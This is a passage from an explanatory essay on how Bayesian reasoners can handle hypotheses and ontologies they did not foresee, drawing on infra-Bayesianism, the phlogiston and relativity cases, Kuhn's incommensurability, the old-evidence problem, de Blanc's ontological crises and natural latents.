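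*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs are likely to print, including programs that can consult the oracle themselves. A program might use the oracle to predict its own output and then print the opposite. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random in such cases, so the program prints 0 and 1 equally often. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that the hypothesis space of a Bayesian agent with such an oracle can include environments containing other Bayesian agents as powerful as itself.

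*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) credits the 2016 work with the first solution, but notes that it focused on players who act on a hypothesis drawn at random from their posterior. The 2016 work did not fully prove a solution for the ordinary Bayesian players in Kalai and Lehrer's problem, and the 2025 paper does. So a fixed hypothesis space can include agents like its user. But these agents are not computable in the ordinary sense either, since a computer can only approach their choices in the limit.

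### Predicting without the concepts

Someone who could calculate Solomonoff's mixture might still lack the concepts that explain her data. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, describes calculating the probability of the next observation directly from past ones, without first identifying a model. The mixture adds up the weights of all the programs that fit the data, and the forecast does not depend on how any of them works.

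Suppose one program starts with 0 and then always prints the opposite of the previous bit. Another prints 0 in odd-numbered places and 1 in even-numbered ones. The first program uses the idea of a change and the second uses the idea of an odd number, but they print the same sequence forever, so observing more bits cannot provide evidence for one program over the other.

With the mixture, as with a uniform prior, the veterinarian could predict the infections but not explain them. If she also recorded how the farmer stored and injected his vaccine, the best programs might well include a variable that tracked his carelessness. But that variable would be an unlabelled step in a calculation, so someone would still have to recognise what it represented.

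For simple sorting tasks, having a concept is plausibly just being able to make the right predictions. But the veterinarian also wants to explain the infections and tell the farmer what would happen if he changed his habits. A program that only continues the record of what the farmer normally does may be wrong about the effects of such a change, even if all its forecasts so far have been accurate.

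The mixture also depends on how observations are encoded as bits. If 1 means heads and 0 means tails, no program can predict that a coin will land on its edge. A video of the toss would record that outcome even if nobody had thought of it, and some programs would predict the video. Solomonoff's hypothesis space is therefore universal only relative to a way of recording the world.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

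Another response is to drop the requirement that a hypothesis describe the source completely. In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for research on AI alignment, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. For example, a hypothesis can require every even-numbered toss to land heads and place no restriction on the other tosses. It can be true even if the other tosses follow no computable rule or come from an opponent trying to mislead the learner.

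The learner judges an action by its worst expected result over the distributions in the set. If she is sure of this hypothesis, a bet that pays $10 if the next even-numbered toss lands heads is worth $10 to her. The same bet on an odd-numbered toss is worth nothing to her, because heads might never come up on those tosses. A bet on tails for that odd-numbered toss is also worth nothing, so she would pay nothing for either bet, even though one of them must win. That caution makes sense against an opponent but seems excessive for an ordinary coin.

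Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies how well such learners can do when they choose repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs, like a row of slot machines. She gives an algorithm and proves limits on its regret, which is how far it falls short of what it could have guaranteed given the right hypothesis. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends these results to a wider range of decisions. In one class of models it considers, a hypothesis partly predicts the result of only one recommended action in each situation.

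*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compared infra-Bayesian agents with standard reinforcement learning agents and found that the infra-Bayesian agents did better in the worst case. The method is designed for the worst case, and the result doesn't show that it would do better on average. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines how much computation robust bandit problems need.

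These methods weaken the assumption that the truth is on the list, but they don't remove it. The learner still needs at least one hypothesis whose set allows for what happens. Someone must also specify the possible observations in advance, and can still leave out the coin landing on its edge.

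## When new categories replace old ones

The new hypotheses discussed so far left the old ones in place. The woman with the wrapped book still had "novel" and "poems" as hypotheses after she heard of short stories, and the beetle collector kept her old species when she found a new one. But scientists sometimes give up the categories in which they stated their old hypotheses. Chemists no longer have credences about how much phlogiston a candle contains, and physicists no longer ask whether two distant events are simultaneous without specifying a reference frame.

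### Phlogiston and oxygen

For much of the eighteenth century, chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that combustible things were supposed to contain and release as they burned. They also used it to explain why a metal heated in air turns into a powder, which they called a calx. They thought the metal was a compound of calx and phlogiston, and that heating drove the phlogiston out. In the 1770s and 1780s, the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier reversed this account. In his, the metal is the simple substance and the calx is a compound, formed when the metal takes in oxygen from the air.

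| Phlogiston theory | Nearest sentence in the oxygen theory |
|---|---|
| A metal is a calx combined with phlogiston | A calx is a metal combined with oxygen |
| Burning charcoal releases phlogiston | Burning charcoal combines with oxygen |
| A candle burns brightly in dephlogisticated air | A candle burns brightly in oxygen |
| The calx weighs more than the metal did | The calx weighs more than the metal did |

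The last sentence is the same in both theories. The two sentences in the third row are about the same gas, but only the old name implies that it has lost something. The first two old sentences have no exact counterpart, because the new theory has no substance that all metals and fuels contain and give off.

Thomas Kuhn, the historian who made such changes central to the philosophy of science, used this example. Sankey (1993) explains in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* that Kuhn argued chemists had to learn "phlogiston", "principle" and "element" together as a group, and that modern chemistry has no equivalent for them. A modern chemist can say, case by case, what an eighteenth-century chemist was referring to, but that is not a translation. Sankey adds that a change of meaning does not by itself prevent translation, since a phrase can often replace a missing word. Translation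 fails only if the later theory cannot define the old term.

People can still understand sentences that use the old categories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn thought a historian learns the old vocabulary as a second language and keeps it separate from her own.

### Two flashes of light

In Newtonian physics, two events are either simultaneous or not, whoever observes them. In Einstein's theory of relativity, whether they are simultaneous depends on the frame of reference, a system for assigning positions and times to events, such as one that moves with a train.

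Suppose two lamps stand 300 metres apart beside a straight track and flash at the same time in the frame of the ground. A train travels at speed v from the first lamp towards the second. In the train's frame, the second lamp flashes earlier than the first by

v × 300 m / [c² × √(1 − v²/c²)],

where c is the speed of light. At 30 metres per second, the difference is a tenth of a trillionth of a second. At 60% of the speed of light, it is 0.75 millionths of a second.

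Neither the ground's frame nor the train's is more correct, so "the flashes were simultaneous" has no exact counterpart in relativity. "The flashes were simultaneous relative to the ground" is a claim about the flashes and a frame, and it can be true while "the flashes were simultaneous relative to the train" is false. Some of the old propositions survive. If light from one event could reach the location of a second event before the second happens, the first is earlier in every frame.

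A defender of absolute time could keep the old proposition by supposing that one frame is the true one, although no measurement can identify it. Observations do not rule this out, so physicists who gave up absolute simultaneity were also judging that a distinction with no observable consequences was not worth keeping.

### Why neither refinement nor expansion fits

Relativity replaces the old possibilities rather than splitting them into finer ones. For example, the flashes could be simultaneous relative to the ground but not relative to the train. That possibility doesn't belong inside the old "simultaneous" or the old "not simultaneous", because both assumed a single answer. Someone could put it inside "simultaneous" by treating the ground's frame as the one that counts, but a passenger could equally well choose the train's frame and put it inside "not simultaneous".

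Relativity also rules out an old possibility, whereas an expansion would only add new ones. Under relativity, flashes at two different places cannot be simultaneous in every frame, so someone who adopts it cannot keep that possibility alongside the new ones.

The phlogiston case looks more like an expansion at first. Listing the two theories as rivals, each with a credence, would have described a chemist's position well while the dispute lasted. The difficulty comes when she gives up the old theory. Suppose she had a credence of 0.8 that charcoal contains more phlogiston than the same weight of iron, and 0.2 that iron contains more. Reverse Bayesianism requires her to keep the ratio at 4 to 1, but she can't if she no longer has a credence in either claim. If she instead counts both as false, because both imply that phlogiston exists, each has credence 0 and the ratio is undefined. In either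 case, she can't work out from her old credences how much oxygen charcoal takes up.

Kuhn used his no-overlap principle to explain why a new category may have to replace an old one. The principle allows two kinds to share members only if one kind includes the other, as animals include dogs. Ptolemy's astronomy counted the Sun as a planet and the Earth as something else, while Copernicus did the reverse. Both counted Mars as a planet, so the two kinds overlap, but neither includes the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Kuhn concluded that astronomers could not add the new concept of a planet to the old vocabulary and had to replace the old concept.

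A Bayesian does not have to accept this principle, because an algebra can contain overlapping sets. An astronomer could define "Ptolemy's planets" and "Copernicus's planets" by listing their members, and assign credences to claims about both. This works because Ptolemy and Copernicus were sorting the same visible bodies. The method is harder to apply to phlogiston, which nobody could define by listing samples, or to simultaneity, which was a relation between two events and is now a relation between two events and a reference frame.

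### Comparing the two schemes

Kuhn held that we can compare theories even when we can't translate one into the other. He took the word "incommensurable" from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square have no common unit of length, but we can still compare them as precisely as we like.

A Bayesian comparison doesn't need a translation either. It needs only some observations to which both schemes give a probability. Suppose that a set of measurements has probability one in a million under the old scheme and one in ten thousand under the new one. Then

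P(data given new) / P(data given old) = 10⁻⁴ / 10⁻⁶ = 100,

so the data favour the new scheme by 100 to 1. The calculation does not match any of the old scheme's unobserved quantities with any of the new scheme's.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who introduced the idea of incommensurability in the same year as Kuhn, would have objected that there are no shared data. He thought that even observation sentences get their meaning from a theory. For an Aristotelian, "the ball fell" means that the ball moved towards its natural place, while for a Newtonian it means that gravity pulled it. If he was right, people using the two schemes are not assigning probabilities to the same thing.

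Feyerabend's point seems too strong for most measurements. Two chemists who disagree about phlogiston can agree that a balance reads 7 grams, and that is enough for the calculation. Kuhn later held that most terms keep their meaning through a revolution and only a small group causes problems. Feyerabend's point matters more when scientists describe their results in theoretical terms, such as how much phlogiston a sample has lost.

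The difficulty in the actual dispute was that the evidence did not clearly favour one side. Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, argues against the common view that Lavoisier's theory fitted the facts better. Weight is the usual example, since a metal should not get heavier by losing something. But in 1784 the English chemist Henry Cavendish had a version of the phlogiston theory that avoided this. He took dephlogisticated air to be water without its phlogiston, so that

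metal + dephlogisticated air = metal + (water − phlogiston) = (metal − phlogiston) + water.

Adding the gas to a metal therefore has the same result as removing phlogiston and adding water, and in both cases the product is heavier. If the weights are equally probable under both theories, measuring them doesn't change the odds between the theories. Cavendish thought it would be very hard to decide between the theories by experiment, and kept the phlogiston theory because it explained everything "at least as well as Mr. Lavoisier's".

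Lavoisier's theory also had failures. He held that the heat of a fire comes from caloric, a fluid that oxygen releases when it stops being a gas. But gunpowder burns well without air, and the oxygen in it is already solid. He also thought that all acids contain oxygen, which is false of hydrochloric acid. Chang concludes that comparing the theories would require an agreed measure of how well each fitted the whole range of experiments.

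In principle, Bayesians can compare theories by the probability each gives to all the data together. But the theories often didn't specify a probability for what chemists saw. Joseph Priestley reported that distilled water turned blue and then green as he passed a gas into it, and neither theory implied how likely that was. A chemist who wanted to include the result would have had to supply the missing probabilities herself. If she left it out, her answer would have depended on which experiments she chose to count.

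### Where the new scheme gets its prior

Even a result that favors the new scheme over the old one by 100 to 1 only multiplies someone's starting odds by 100. If the two schemes share all the probability, the new scheme rises to about 0.09 from a prior of one in a thousand, and to 0.99 from even odds. Updating provides the factor of 100 but not the new scheme's prior, as with any new hypothesis. Taking that prior from a catch-all hypothesis would run into Earman's objections, which Wenmackers and Romeijn report, and would leave open how much of the catch-all's probability the new scheme should receive.

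In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn compared switching allegiance between paradigms to a conversion, which logic and neutral experience cannot force. On this view, evidence alone can't settle the choice, so it depends partly on persuasion. Many readers took him to mean that the choice is irrational. Sankey notes that Kuhn later rejected this reading and named values that scientists share, such as accuracy, simplicity, consistency and fruitfulness. Scientists can still weigh these values differently, so no rule compels them all to choose the same theory.

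A Bayesian can accept most of this. Arguments about simplicity or consistency with other theories are reasons for giving a new scheme a higher or lower prior, and people can be persuaded by good reasons. The disagreement also matters less as evidence accumulates. If a second, independent set of measurements favours the new scheme by another 100 to 1, the person who started at one in a thousand reaches 0.91 and the person who started at even odds reaches 0.9999. But this convergence assumes that both gave the new scheme some probability and agree on what it predicts, and early arguments are often about these two points.

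The history of chemistry gives some support to the idea that new categories replace old ones gradually. Chang argues that the records show European chemists switching to Lavoisier's theory more slowly and less completely than historians have often described. Chang also argues that no standard theory of scientific method can explain the sudden, almost unanimous switch in those accounts.

### Evidence that everyone already knew

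A new scheme usually has to prove itself on old data, because its inventors built it to account for what people already knew. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, argued that conditionalisation makes this impossible. Suppose scientists already know the evidence E when someone proposes a theory T. Then P(E) is 1, so P(E given T) is also 1, and

P(T given E) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T).

In Bayesian updating, evidence that is already known leaves a theory's probability unchanged. Yet such evidence has persuaded scientists many times. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century, and other physicists found this very impressive.

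One reply is to use the credence the physicist would have had if she had not known about the drift. This is natural for a coin, where someone who has seen two heads and a tail uses the probability that result had before the tosses, not its probability of 1 afterwards. But Glymour pointed out that there was no comparable moment for Mercury. Urbain Le Verrier calculated the drift in the mid-nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher value around 1890. Both relied on an approximation that nobody had justified, so a mathematical error remained possible until Eric Doolittle confirmed Newcomb's figure by another method in 1912. Belief in the drift grew in stages, and it is unclear which stage a physicist in 1915 should go back to.

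She also can't change one credence and leave the others alone. Suppose she gives general relativity a probability of 0.2 and thinks that it implies the drift. If she replaces her credence of 1 in the drift with an imagined 0.1, Bayes's theorem gives general relativity a probability of 0.2 × 1/0.1, which is 2. To get a sensible answer, she has to work out the probability of the drift from all the theories that might be true:

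P(E) = P(E given T) × P(T) + P(E given not-T) × P(not-T).

If she thinks the drift had a probability of 0.05 under the alternatives, its total probability is 0.2 + 0.04, or 0.24, and the theory's posterior is 0.83. But the alternatives include theories nobody has stated, and she doesn't know how probable the drift is under those, which is the same problem the catch-all had.

Glymour considered a more elaborate procedure, in which an agent lowers her credence in the drift to its historical value, adjusts her other credences by Jeffrey's rule, and then conditionalises on the drift. Because Jeffrey's rule leaves credences conditional on the drift unchanged, she ends with the credences she started with. The rise in her credence in the theory at the last step could still measure how strongly the drift supports it.

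Daniel Garber and others argued instead that what physicists learned in 1915 was that the theory implied the drift. A perfect logician would have known this as soon as she understood the theory, but real people have to work it out. Suppose a physicist assigns general relativity a probability of 0.2 before anyone does the calculation. She thinks the calculation has a 0.9 chance of giving the right drift if the theory is true and a 0.05 chance if it is false. A successful calculation then raises the theory's probability to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04), or about 0.82.

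This is a better description of what happened, and Glymour thought it correct in a sense. But he doubted that implication is all that matters in the relation between theory and evidence, because some theories imply the evidence without being supported by it. For example, a theory with an irrelevant claim added still implies everything it did before.

Wenmackers and Romeijn are sympathetic to this reply too, but point out that it requires the theory, the evidence and the relation between them to be in the algebra already. A physicist who has never heard of general relativity has no credence in it to raise. The question of how to include a new scheme therefore comes before the question of how old evidence can support it, and their open-minded Bayesianism addresses them in that order.

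None of these replies removes the suspicion that a scheme fits known data because someone adjusted it until it did. Bayesian statistics can partly address this if the scheme's flexibility has been recorded. Suppose the old scheme gives the data a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the new one has an adjustable number with 1,000 equally probable values. One value gives the data a probability of 0.1, and the rest make the data practically impossible. Someone who uses only the best value will conclude that the data favour the new scheme by 0.1/10⁻⁶, or 100,000 to 1. Averaged over all the values, the probability is 0.1/1,000, or 10⁻⁴, and the ratio falls to 100 to 1.

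This corrects for adjustments within the scheme, but not for the schemes that its inventors tried and discarded. Phlogiston theorists faced the same suspicion. Richard Kirwan tried to save the theory by supposing that a calx takes up water or "fixed air" (carbon dioxide), depending on the temperature, which accounted for weights he already knew. Later experiments found no fixed air in a calx unless the sample had contained carbon, and Kirwan gave up the theory.

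### Should we reason about models instead of propositions?

Some critics of Bayesian epistemology think cases like these show a mistake in its starting point, the idea that beliefs are credences in propositions that are either true or false. Their first argument is that hardly any interesting claim is exactly true. General relativity conflicts with quantum mechanics, so it is probably not the complete truth, but it is closer to the truth than Newton's physics, which is closer than Aristotle's. If a physicist has to give a credence to "this theory is exactly true", it should be close to zero for all three, so the credences don't show which theory is closer to the truth.

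They therefore prefer to reason about whole models and how close each comes to the truth. "The Earth is a sphere" is nearly true, but it implies that every point on the surface is equally far from the centre, which rules out mountains. Treating the sphere as a model avoids this problem, because the points only have to be equally far from the centre within the model. How well the model fits the Earth is a separate question, and the answer may differ for an astronomer and a skier.

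The second argument is that scientists spend most of their effort on building models, and Bayes's theorem does little to help with that. Statisticians sometimes measure evidence in bits. One bit rules out half of a set of equally probable hypotheses, so thirty bits would pick out one theory from a billion. If physicists had a list that included the correct theory of quantum gravity, they should have identified the theory long ago. The critics conclude that Bayesianism describes a special case, in which someone has already built all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is true.

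Defenders of Bayesianism reply that they only ever meant propositions to have meaning within a model. A sentence such as "the shop is 500 metres away" gets its meaning from the speaker's picture of the world, including what she is likely to mean by it. If the sentence is only roughly true, one should ask how many metres it is off by, which a number between "true" and "false" would hide. A model can also contain vague quantities. In a simple Bayesian model of a gas, someone who knew the velocity of every particle would still be slightly uncertain about the temperature, because the model treats temperature as a separate variable and the velocities only as evidence about it.

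This is a good reply to the argument from vagueness. The critics also admit that they cannot yet define degrees of truth, and Karl Popper's attempt to define them failed on technical grounds. Kullback-Leibler divergence can already rank false models without a notion of partial truth, but only by the accuracy of their predictions.

The reply is a much weaker answer to the second argument. If a proposition has meaning only within a model, then someone whose model cannot express it cannot assign it a meaningful probability. She has to revise her ontology first, and the reply does not explain how. Defenders point to Bayesian model comparison, but she can use it to choose between the old model and the new one only after someone has built both.

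Another version of the objection is that probability theory extends the logic of whole sentences joined by "and", "or" and "not", while scientists also reason about things, kinds and relations, using words such as "every" and "some". Critics doubt that probability theory can extend that reasoning too. Defenders answer that one can assign a probability to "every metal gains weight when it burns" as easily as to any other sentence. They are right once the vocabulary is settled. But when physicists gave up absolute simultaneity, they replaced a relation between two events with a relation between two events and a reference frame. Assigning probabilities to sentences in the old vocabulary would not have suggested that change.

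### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

If people change their ontology, they need a way to carry over what they had in the old one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies this problem for goals. Suppose a programmer gives an artificial agent the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum description of the world in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer be well defined.

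De Blanc's example is a corridor. The agent starts with a model in which the corridor has four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. To translate the goal, de Blanc looks for two maps, one from the new places to the old and one from the old to the new. A map can divide a place between several others, with probabilities. The maps should pass two tests:

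1. Translate a place into the other model, make a move there, and translate the result back. This should match the result of making the move in the original model.
2. The agent should expect to see the same things in a place and in its translation.

A computer searched for the pair of maps with the smallest total error, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new corridor corresponded to the ends of the old one. Its second and fourth places corresponded to the old second and third, and its middle place corresponded about equally to both. The translated goal therefore gives full value to the right-hand end and none elsewhere, as one would hope.

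The result is less tidy for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same map would give full value to the new second place and about half to the middle one. The old goal doesn't determine whether that is right.

The same map could translate credences. An agent certain that it is in the middle of the five places would split its credence in the old model about equally between the second and third of four. But the method requires the two models to have the same moves and observations and a similar structure, and de Blanc calls it ad hoc and too slow for large models. A longer corridor is also a mild change of ontology. Translating claims about absolute simultaneity would require choosing a reference frame before building the map.

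De Blanc also suggests removing the distinction between uncertainty about which model is right and uncertainty about the state of the world within a model. One could put everything into a single model and define the goal for only some of its states, but the agent would then need a way to extend the goal to the rest.

### Variables that survive a change of theory

De Blanc starts with two ontologies and looks for a translation between them. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when someone can be sure that a concept will translate into an ontology she has never seen. They study latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain observations but nobody observes directly.

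Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of two observations, X₁ and X₂. They agree on the probability of every combination of results, but may use completely different latent variables. Two conditions matter:

- Mediation: once the value of the latent variable is given, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the variable explains everything that connects them.
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out the value of the latent variable.

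A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For example, suppose every bag of marbles is all black or all white, and some marbles are chipped, independently of one another. X₁ is the colour and condition of one marble, and X₂ is the colour and condition of another from the same bag. The colour shared by the bag's marbles is a natural latent, because either marble reveals it, and once we know it, the first marble gives no further information about the second.

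Bob might explain the marbles by which factory made the bag, without ever thinking about the bag's colour. Suppose two factories make only black bags and a third makes only white ones. The factory also satisfies mediation, and anyone who knows the factory can work out the colour. But knowing the colour doesn't always identify the factory, since a black bag could come from either of two.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that this holds in general. If one variable satisfies mediation and another satisfies redundancy, the first determines the second. The idea is that whatever both observations reveal must be something they share, and everything they share passes through the mediating variable. So if Alice uses a natural latent, she can work out its value from any variable Bob uses that satisfies mediation.

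They also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once X₁ is known, it gives no further information about X₂. He can also use X₂, for the same reason. For Alice's variable to follow from whatever he chooses, it must follow from each observation alone, a condition called redundancy.

Few real variables meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. In their example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the two batches are independent given the bias. The majority result from the first batch almost satisfies redundancy, because one can nearly always infer it from the second batch. With a uniform prior on the bias, the average uncertainty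 left after this inference is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Most of the uncertainty comes from almost fair coins.

Temperature is the main physical example. Any moderately large part of a gas in equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of the gas's temperature, and distant parts are nearly independent once the temperature is known. Feyerabend used temperature as an example of an incommensurable concept, because it means different things in thermodynamics and in the theory of moving particles. The theorem is compatible with this because it concerns the value of the temperature, not its meaning. It implies that one can work out the temperature from something in a later theory, whatever that theory takes heat to be.

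The same reasoning helps to explain what survived from phlogiston theory. When a metal turns into a calx in a closed vessel, a chemist can get a good estimate of how much the metal and the air have exchanged from either the weight the metal gains or the amount of air that disappears. Any theory that explains why these two measurements are correlated must contain a variable that determines the amount exchanged, whether it describes the exchange as oxygen entering the metal or phlogiston leaving it. That amount therefore carries over to the oxygen theory even though phlogiston is abandoned.

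Absolute time is a similar case, as long as the clocks move slowly. Good clocks all show nearly the same time, and their small errors are independent, so a successor to Newton's physics had to contain something that plays the role of a common time at low speeds. At 60% of the speed of light, Newtonian physics and relativity predict different clock readings, so the theorem does not apply.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use these conditions to check whether their concepts are likely to survive in future theories. The check is limited because many sets of observations have no natural latent. It also requires both theories to predict the same results and divide the observations in the same way, and the future theory to explain everything that connects those observations. Alice can use the theorem to establish that her variable will have a counterpart in Bob's theory, but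 not to form his concepts before he does or to choose a prior for his theory once she has heard of it.
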